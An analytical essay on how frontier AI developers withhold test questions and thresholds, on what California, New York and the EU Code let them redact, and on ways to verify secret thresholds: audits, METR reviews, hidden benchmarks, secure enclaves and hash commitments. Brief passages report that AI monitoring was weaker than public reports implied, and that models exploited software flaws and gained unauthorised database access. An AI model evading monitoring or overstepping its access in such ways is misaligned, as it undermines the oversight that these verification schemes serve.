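A developer could better justify withholding test questions by first publishing the threshold, the score, the number of questions, the average score of human experts and a redacted example. It could then explain that the withheld questions identify steps where untrained people usually fail, and that the answers show how to get past them. It should also explain why an attacker could not easily find the same help elsewhere. If the answers are all in standard textbooks, the security argument fails, although the developer might still want to withhold the questions to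 prevent contamination.

A developer that withholds a question because it could help an attacker should state that reason separately from contamination, because the two reasons last for different lengths of time. If contamination is the only concern, the developer can publish the question once it stops using it. A dangerous question may have to stay secret for much longer. Setting a date to review each decision would help the developer find material that has since become public or no longer helps an attacker.

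Readers also need to know whether the withheld material could change the conclusion. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped xAI write its test, also assesses models before release. It promises to state whether redactions materially affect its findings. It decides what is hazardous using BioTIER, an existing standard, or by consulting outside experts, and it does not let developers remove results just because they are unfavourable. A developer could apply the same rules to its own reports.

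Finally, the developer should name someone independent who has seen what it left out. Under the STREAM standard, a developer loses no credit for omitting sensitive details if it confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and if that party provides a statement about them. In the virology example, the independent party could confirm that the hidden questions match the published description and are as dangerous as the developer claims.

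## What the law lets a developer withhold

When Magic wrote its policy in 2024, no law required it to publish one, so it could withhold any part of it. The closest thing to a rule was the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies had made in Seoul that May. California and the European Union have since adopted rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three let a developer keep parts of a trigger from the public, but they differ in how much a regulator can see.

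### The exception in the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. According to a closing note, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but the note doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

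The promise of public transparency has an exception, and each company judges for itself whether it applies. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether the quoted phrase applies to both reasons. If it applies only to commercial information, a company may withhold anything that adds even slightly to risk, which could cover almost any detail of a dangerous-capability test. Applying it to both makes more sense, because a company would then have to weigh the danger of each disclosure against the benefit to the public.

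Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Anthropic similarly gave its list of weapons capabilities only to selected organisations. The EU later turned this expectation of sharing into a detailed duty to inform a regulator, while California mostly left it out.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA, requires these companies to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a frontier safety policy. A start-up like Magic may well fall below the revenue limit.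 In that case, if it trained a large enough model, it would have to publish only a short report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not expressly require the developer to state those thresholds. A developer could describe who sets them, what evidence those people use and how often they review the results without giving a number.

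An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee described amendments that would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. The enacted law has no such explicit requirement. A later Assembly analysis concluded that the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This history supports the view that a developer may leave the number out, since legislators considered stronger wording and did not keep it. A court could still decide that a developer cannot adequately describe its approach to thresholds without saying what they are.

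A developer may redact a published document only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law does not list preventing contamination or gaming as a reason for withholding information. A developer could still argue that its test questions are trade secrets, which is plausible if experts spent months writing them and publication would make them useless. It could also argue that public safety depends on having a test that still works. Both arguments are much weaker for withholding a threshold.

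However, the duty to explain applies only to redactions. Suppose one developer states a 60% threshold in its framework and then blacks out the number. It must tell readers that it removed something, give a reason and keep the original. Another developer, which writes only that it uses "internal thresholds", has none of these duties because it has redacted nothing. The law therefore favours the less informative document. California could remove this advantage by requiring developers to list every threshold they have set but not published.

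The state has some ways to deal with a misused threshold. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. This could apply to the developer that raised its threshold from 55% to 60% after its model scored 58%, since its announcement was arguably misleading. If its framework promised to fix thresholds before testing, the developer also broke its own rules. It could argue in its defense that it had found real faults in the test, because the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

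Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the Attorney General would first have to find out about the change. An employee might reveal it. The law bars developers from using contracts to stop staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents from reporting violations to the Attorney General. This may be the law's best protection against the misuse of a secret threshold, since those employees are among the few people who know the number.

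The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million limit and a smaller share for the leading developers. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt them more than the fine.

SB 53 gives no state agency an express right to see an unredacted framework on request. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the summaries need not include tests or thresholds. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a confidentiality agreement under the unpublished federal testing framework could override a duty to publish.

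### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

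*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) goes much further than California on thresholds. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it requires a signatory to define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also justify its tiers, describe the safeguards each would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation.

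The Code does not define "measurable". The word could mean that each tier needs a test score, or only that a competent assessor could tell whether a model had reached it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes one tier with numbers, which a model reaches by solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR warns, though, that the template doesn't always explain how a developer would measure the other tiers. If specialists writing a template left some tiers without a measure, many companies will probably do the same, at least until the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, objects.

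The AI Office receives far more information than any agency in California. A signatory must give it the unredacted framework within five business days of approving the framework. The signatory must also submit a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The report must include all results relevant to the model's risks, explain how the company scored the tests and brought out the model's abilities, and give details of the safety margins.

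It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer therefore has to disclose some of its private test questions, but five samples are a limited check. If one question in five were faulty, five random samples would include at least one faulty question about 67% of the time. If only one in fifty were faulty, the chance would be about 10%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and a developer with a private benchmark should expect such a request when a model scores just below a tier. Signatories must keep detailed records of their tests for at least ten years after releasing the model.

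Under the Code, the public may get very little information. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to weigh the commercial harm against the public benefit. The signatory also doesn't have to tell readers what it removed or why. In this respect the Code requires less of developers than California does, even though it requires much fuller disclosure to the regulator.

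### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had agreed with the legislature on amendments to bring the act closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

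The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same size limits as SB 53 and nearly the same redaction clause. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds. This makes it harder to defend a framework with no numbers, because the threshold is an obvious detail to include. A developer could still argue that a long account of its procedures is detailed enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

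The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's law, under which the state's attorney general and homeland security division could have obtained a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. The final law omits this useful power. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contact people.

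The law lets that office write further rules, including rules that require developers to send it their frameworks. It does not specify whether developers would send the full versions or the published ones. If the office asked only for the published versions, it would learn nothing it couldn't read on the developers' websites.

Other states are taking the same approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

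### One private trigger under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer has signed the EU Code and uses a trigger like Magic's, but is large enough for all three sets of rules to apply. It runs its dangerous-capability tests only on models that solve at least 60% of a private set of 300 programming tasks. Its public framework mentions "internal thresholds" but gives no number. In December 2026 a new model scores 52%, and the developer wants to release it in California, New York and Europe without further tests.

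In California, a developer can probably keep its benchmarks and thresholds private. It must publish its framework and, by the time it releases a model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary could truthfully state that the model did not reach the level at which the company runs further tests, but it would be misleading to imply that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities and found none.

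The 60% probably counts as a threshold under SB 53, which covers thresholds that a developer uses to identify and assess dangerous capabilities. Although this one measures ordinary programming, it determines whether the developer looks for those capabilities.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material modification of its framework within 30 days, with a justification. But if the developer later raises the threshold from 60% to 70%, and the 60% was only in an internal document, it could claim that the framework had not changed, and the public would not learn of the increase.

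The trigger would not meet the European Code's requirements even if the developer disclosed the number. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, so a low score on a programming test cannot excuse it from looking for dangerous capabilities. The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier. The company must also know the older model well, which would usually rule out comparing the new model with a competitor's closed model, as Magic's relative threshold did.

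The developer could keep using its private benchmark for early checks during training, but it would have to describe and justify the timing of those checks in its framework. It is less certain whether the framework must include the 60% figure, because the Code requires only a "high-level description" of some processes. The AI Office could still ask for records of the developer's key decisions, but the public summary could omit the figure.

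New York would require nothing in December. From 1 January, if the model was still operating in the state, the developer would need a framework that describes its thresholds in detail. The phrase "internal thresholds" alone would probably not be enough.

| | California | EU Code | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Its approach to thresholds and a summary of test results | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary for managing risk | A detailed account of how it handles thresholds and a summary of test results |
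| Send to a regulator | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The unredacted framework, all relevant test results and sample inputs and outputs | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, plus ownership and contact details |
| Keep | Anything it redacts, for five years | Detailed test records, for ten years after release | Anything it redacts, for five years |
| Leave the 60% out of the public version? | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Doubtful |

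A cautious developer could satisfy all three by publishing the 60%, keeping the tasks private and running the full tests anyway.

### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

Some leading developers have omitted their thresholds instead of visibly redacting them, as OpenAI did in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI did in its June 2026 framework. xAI's removal of its two numerical limits seems to have been a material modification, in which case SB 53 required the company to publish a justification. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes visibly redacted versions of its risk reports. The law may not have caused any of this, because Magic was already withholding its thresholds in 2024.

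It is unclear how often developers have formally used the redaction clause, or whether the Attorney General has taken action under the law. From January 2027 California must publish annual summaries of safety incidents and of reports from employees, but these may not answer either question, and they don't have to count redactions. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported in February that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought it was too soon to judge the law. He was also defending it against President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which discourages states from regulating AI.

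*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should put the law into practice. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It finds that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

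Singer and colleagues also say that California, as it implements the law, chooses how much detail safety frameworks must include. This choice may matter more for undisclosed thresholds than the redaction clause does, since a developer doesn't need to redact a number it never had to include. Ziosi, a co-author, helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. Another co-author has since joined Anthropic, and a third has joined the California office that receives developers' reports.

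Their description of the bargain is generous to SB 53 as it stands, because the law relies much more on trust than on verification. A developer must describe its approach to using third-party assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. Wiener's previous bill, which the governor vetoed, included a section on third-party audits, and in February Wiener said such provisions might return under the next governor.

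Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. An auditor could compare a model's score with an undisclosed threshold only if the developer had kept a dated record of the threshold. SB 53 requires the developer to keep such a record only if it wrote the threshold into a published document and then redacted it.

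## Letting outsiders check what the public cannot see

Independent audits are one of several arrangements between full secrecy and full publication. All these arrangements require readers to trust somebody, but some help show that a score is genuine, while others help show only that a threshold stayed the same.

### Third-party audits

In an audit, a developer gives an outside organisation confidential access to its records, models and staff, and the organisation reports its conclusions. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggested audits as one way to grade safety policies. Only four companies had published such a policy at the time.

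Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues developed the idea in much more detail in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They argue that companies cannot earn trust by publication alone, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The auditors they propose would examine governance records, training processes and the inner workings of models, and interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

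Audits vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

The level of an audit matters when a threshold is secret. If a developer announces only that its model stayed below an internal threshold, auditors doing a light audit might just read the documents the developer supplies and confirm that a score of 52% is below a threshold of 60%. They would probably miss a backdated document. In a deeper audit, they could also check the company's own systems to see when staff wrote the threshold down, ask staff why they chose it, and rerun the test.

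Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no audit can currently rule out that a company has seriously misled its auditors.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A finding that one model scored below the threshold therefore should not cover a later version with better tools.

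The auditor's independence is harder to secure, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from wider auditing, though the oversight body would constrain those organisations too.

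### What METR learned from the unredacted report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarized what Anthropic was removing from the public version. When METR revised its review of a February 2026 report, it published the original and the revision together and explained the differences (METR, 2026).

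*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

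Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. The review let METR warn readers, without publishing the examples, that the public evidence was too favourable.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they relied on that report being accurate. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. However, a veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. If a company blocked one harsh review and allowed three mild ones, the public would see only the mild ones.

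METR has since gained more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and the closest access. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

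SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic can stop it from publishing its opinion. An independent opinion is especially valuable on these weapons because many private tests and undisclosed thresholds concern them. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

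Developers also still choose their reviewers. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An assessor that needs a company's cooperation for its next project has some reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

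### When the assessor cannot show its evidence

In November 2026 METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

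Readers could follow this disagreement because Anthropic has published its threshold for automated AI research, which can be met if the pace of progress doubles and automation plausibly caused the doubling. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in its other report that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not giving its official view, concluded that Anthropic's models seemed to have crossed the threshold.

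But a true figure of 1.3 would fall well short of a doubling, and the public could not examine the evidence that might narrow the range. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, gives METR's explanation of the redactions in German. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. METR listed the important evidence in a table showing what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

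Such an explanation is useful in itself because it helps readers judge how far to trust the published part. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore give its published evidence more weight than that in the November report.

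*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had already argued in September that much of the talk about auditing was premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If assessors base their verdicts on secret evidence, other researchers cannot challenge the reasoning or use it to develop better methods.

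Cotra's argument is convincing for questions that depend heavily on judgment. METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the acceleration study, and other experts with the same data might have reached different conclusions. The argument is weaker for a numerical trigger, because an auditor needs little judgment to confirm, for example, that a developer set its threshold at 60% in March, tested the model in April and got 52%. A developer that wants outsiders to accept a confidential check should therefore make its claim as specific as it can.

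### Tests that an outside organisation keeps

An auditor usually examines a test that the developer wrote and ran. An outside organisation can instead write the questions, keep them private and run the test itself, so the developer never controls the measurement. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, does this with its ARC-AGI benchmarks, which measure how well AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes three sets of tasks. Anyone can use the public set for research and practice. ARC Prize tests leading commercial models on a semi-private set, which it sends through the developers' APIs. It shares the private set with only a few trusted parties and uses it to rank entries in its prize competition.

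ARC Prize calls the tasks "semi-private" because developers' servers receive them. It requires each developer to agree not to retain the tasks, but accepts that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also warns developers not to use its evaluations to improve their models, which limits what they can learn from repeated testing.

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing models' scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a model may do better on those. If the gap between the two scores shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This is only a warning sign, because the gap also shrinks when models become good at both sets. For example, if the public score rises from 80% to 99% and the semi-private score from 70% to 97%, the gap falls from 10 points to 2, even if nothing has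 leaked.

When outside researchers submit an open-source system, ARC Prize accepts the new score only if the system's public and semi-private results are close enough. It publishes the largest gap it allows for each version of the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, whose two sets are about equally difficult, the results may differ by no more than 3 percentage points, so a system that scored 40% and 35% would fail the check. The limits are wider for the first and third versions, at 10 and 15 points, because their sets differ in difficulty. A developer with a private safety test could publish a similar practice set and a similar rule.

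Outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize to handle the hidden tasks properly and the developers to delete them. ARC Prize's donors include AI companies, but it names all its donors and gives none of them special access to the hidden tasks, unlike OpenAI's arrangement for FrontierMath. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the testing policy, but not each result.

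ARC Prize designed its procedures for public rankings, so some would need to change for use in a safety policy. For an unreleased model, ARC Prize publishes the result up to 30 days after release, but a developer using the result to decide whether to release the model would need it before then. ARC Prize also runs each evaluation once and spends no more than $10,000 on a run. A single run gives a noisy score, and the spending cap could prevent testers from finding everything a model can do. Missing a dangerous capability matters more than misplacing a model on a leaderboard.

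### A sealed exam that becomes public

ARC Prize replaces its hidden tasks every year or so, but outsiders cannot inspect them while they are in use. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose that organisers keep all questions secret until the test is over and then publish everything. The idea comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules and prepare broadly but do not see the problems until the exam.

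The organisers would first publish the rules, including time and tool limits and the scoring method. They would invite outside experts to submit difficult tasks, check these for overlap with existing material and seal the chosen ones. Task authors normally could not enter a model in the same round. Developers would freeze their models before anyone revealed even the type of task, and the organisers would run every model with the same software. After announcing the scores, the organisers would release the tasks and scoring code.

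Publication after the exam lets outsiders look for the kind of errors Epoch AI found in FrontierMath. If the organisers discovered a scoring fault during the exam, they would have to disclose it, fix it and retest every model. A developer running its own safety test could adopt the same rule, which would stop it from correcting only the errors that raised its model's score.

Cruz and Aji admit that the exam would give weaker assurance for closed models, which most leading developers offer. The organisers control the whole test if a developer supplies a copy of its model, but if it offers only online access, they cannot be sure that the same model answers every question or that it has no hidden tools. They could repeat a few questions and look for inconsistent answers, but this would catch only some changes. Cruz and Aji would therefore report the two kinds of result separately.

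Nobody has yet run such an exam for language models, and adapting one to a safety policy would raise further problems. A developer hoping to avoid costly safeguards might submit a weak version of its model, so the organisers would need evidence that the frozen model was the one the developer intended to release. They would also need to elicit the model's abilities themselves.

New questions would also make a fixed threshold harder to interpret. A score of 60% on this year's exam may reflect less ability than 60% on last year's if the new questions are easier. The organisers could measure the change in difficulty by running an older model on both exams. If it scored 40% on last year's and 50% on this year's, they would know that a 60% threshold had become easier to reach.

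Full publication would also be wrong for questions about making weapons. For tasks that could help attackers, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying release or redacting part of the material. Only selected reviewers could then check the most dangerous questions, so the exam would lose some of its advantage. The exam format is better suited to ordinary programming tests such as Magic's.

### Double-blind evaluation

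An outside organisation could keep its questions off a developer's API by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely share the weights of their best models. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep both the questions and the weights private.

The method uses a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it. The machine's chip holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave. Outsiders can compare that fingerprint with the one they expect to check that the enclave is running the agreed program before they send it anything.

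An evaluation proceeds as follows:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's machines. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed software fingerprint and check it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to work out the connection.
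5. They upload the real model, questions and code through encrypted channels.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Either side can black out proprietary parts, provided that a checking program confirms that the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should receive them.

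Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model whose weights are not public. In one trial, they used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing and employs Brundage, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. In the other trial, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

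The trials were a clear advance on a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, which makes the software, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. That pilot ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five sample questions. The new trials protected a company's proprietary model and an outside organisation's private test at the same time. But Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the trials are evidence that the procedure can work, not evidence of how safe the model is.

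They also fell short of the full design. Google could not easily rebuild its model using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that every hidden part used approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. There was also some system software in the enclave that nobody outside Google could rebuild to check its fingerprint.

A bigger weakness was that, in these trials, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's report. An enclave's security depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against its users. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement required more trust in Google. A developer could reduce the problem by using a cloud that neither it nor the evaluator owns, and an independent service to verify the report.

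Even a perfect enclave would leave two problems unsolved. It would protect whatever model the developer uploaded, but would not by itself show that customers receive the same model. The developer also could not point out faulty questions, because it never sees the test. An independent expert would still have to examine the questions, especially if the developer disputed a result that put its model over a threshold.

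The enclave adds less than 5% to the computation, so computing power is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. They tested the method on a model that fits on a single graphics chip and have not yet extended it to the largest models, which need many machines.

An enclave could protect a secret threshold too. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both send their balances to a program they have inspected, which outputs only who has more and then deletes them. A government agency could load a confidential threshold into the enclave alongside its private questions, and the enclave would output only whether the model had reached it. The agency would have to limit the number of attempts, because a developer might otherwise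 work out the threshold by submitting many slightly different models.

### Committing to a threshold in advance

A developer that sets its own threshold can use a much simpler method to prove that it did not change the number after seeing the score. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a file containing the threshold, and afterwards it publishes the file. In Cruz and Aji's exam, the organisers likewise publish a fingerprint of the sealed questions so that anyone can later confirm that the questions were not replaced.

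A standard program called a hash function produces the fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single character in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to make two different files with the same string.

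Take the developer that lowered its standards by raising its threshold from 55% to 60% after its model scored 58%. With a fingerprint, the sequence would have gone like this:

1. On 1 March, the developer writes a file that reads "Cyber test, version 3. Threshold: 55%. Average of five runs." It adds a long random string and publishes the file's fingerprint.
2. In April it tests the model, which scores 58%.
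3. On 1 June it publishes the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the fingerprint from March.

If the developer changed 55% to 60% before publishing the file, the fingerprints would not match. The developer therefore has to either reveal the original threshold, which the model exceeded, or refuse to publish the file and attract suspicion.

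The random string is essential because so few thresholds are possible. Without it, anyone who knew or guessed the wording of the file could write 101 versions, one for each whole number from 0 to 100, and calculate all their fingerprints in less than a second. One of them would match the published fingerprint and reveal the threshold months early. Adding a decimal place to the threshold would raise the number of versions to only 1,001.

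A random 128-bit string has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a snooper would have to try them with every possible threshold. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all for one threshold would take about 10 trillion years. The developer has to generate the string at random and keep it secret until June. A guessable string, such as the date or the model's name, would give almost no protection.

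The developer should make a separate fingerprint, with its own random string, for the test questions. If it put the threshold and the questions in one file, it could not reveal the threshold without also revealing the questions. With two files, it can publish the threshold in June and keep the questions private for as long as necessary. A third-party assessor could still compare the questions with their fingerprint and confirm the developer had used the test it committed to.

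A dishonest developer could still exploit the method by publishing a separate fingerprint for every threshold from 50% to 70% and later revealing only the most convenient one. To prevent this, developers should keep a public, numbered list with exactly one threshold fingerprint for each test, and promise to open every file by a fixed date. They should also lodge each fingerprint with someone independent, so that they cannot replace it or change its date. Developers that file their full policies with a regulator may already have a dated record, but the public cannot check it.

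The developer could also run the test in secret first and choose the threshold afterwards. Committing to a threshold before the model's training finishes makes this harder, although the developer might already have tested an unfinished version. Only someone with access to the company's records could look for such a test. For a relative threshold like Magic's, a fingerprint can fix the size of the lead but not the competitors' scores, so the developer would have to list the competing models in the file or state the date on which it will choose them.

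Most importantly, the fingerprint proves that the threshold did not change, but not that it was sensible. A developer could commit to adding safeguards at a score of 95% on a test where 60% already indicates serious danger, and keep that promise without ever adding any. The fingerprint also does not prove that the developer measured the score honestly. An assessor who saw the file in March could object to the 95% threshold before the developer relied on it. The public would not learn of the problem until June, when the model might already be in use.

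## The confidential US testing framework and public trust

Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides how good at hacking a model must be to qualify for a US government review before release. The NSA doesn't build or sell the models, so it lacks a developer's commercial reason to weaken the threshold. But most of the rule is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

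### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

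The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

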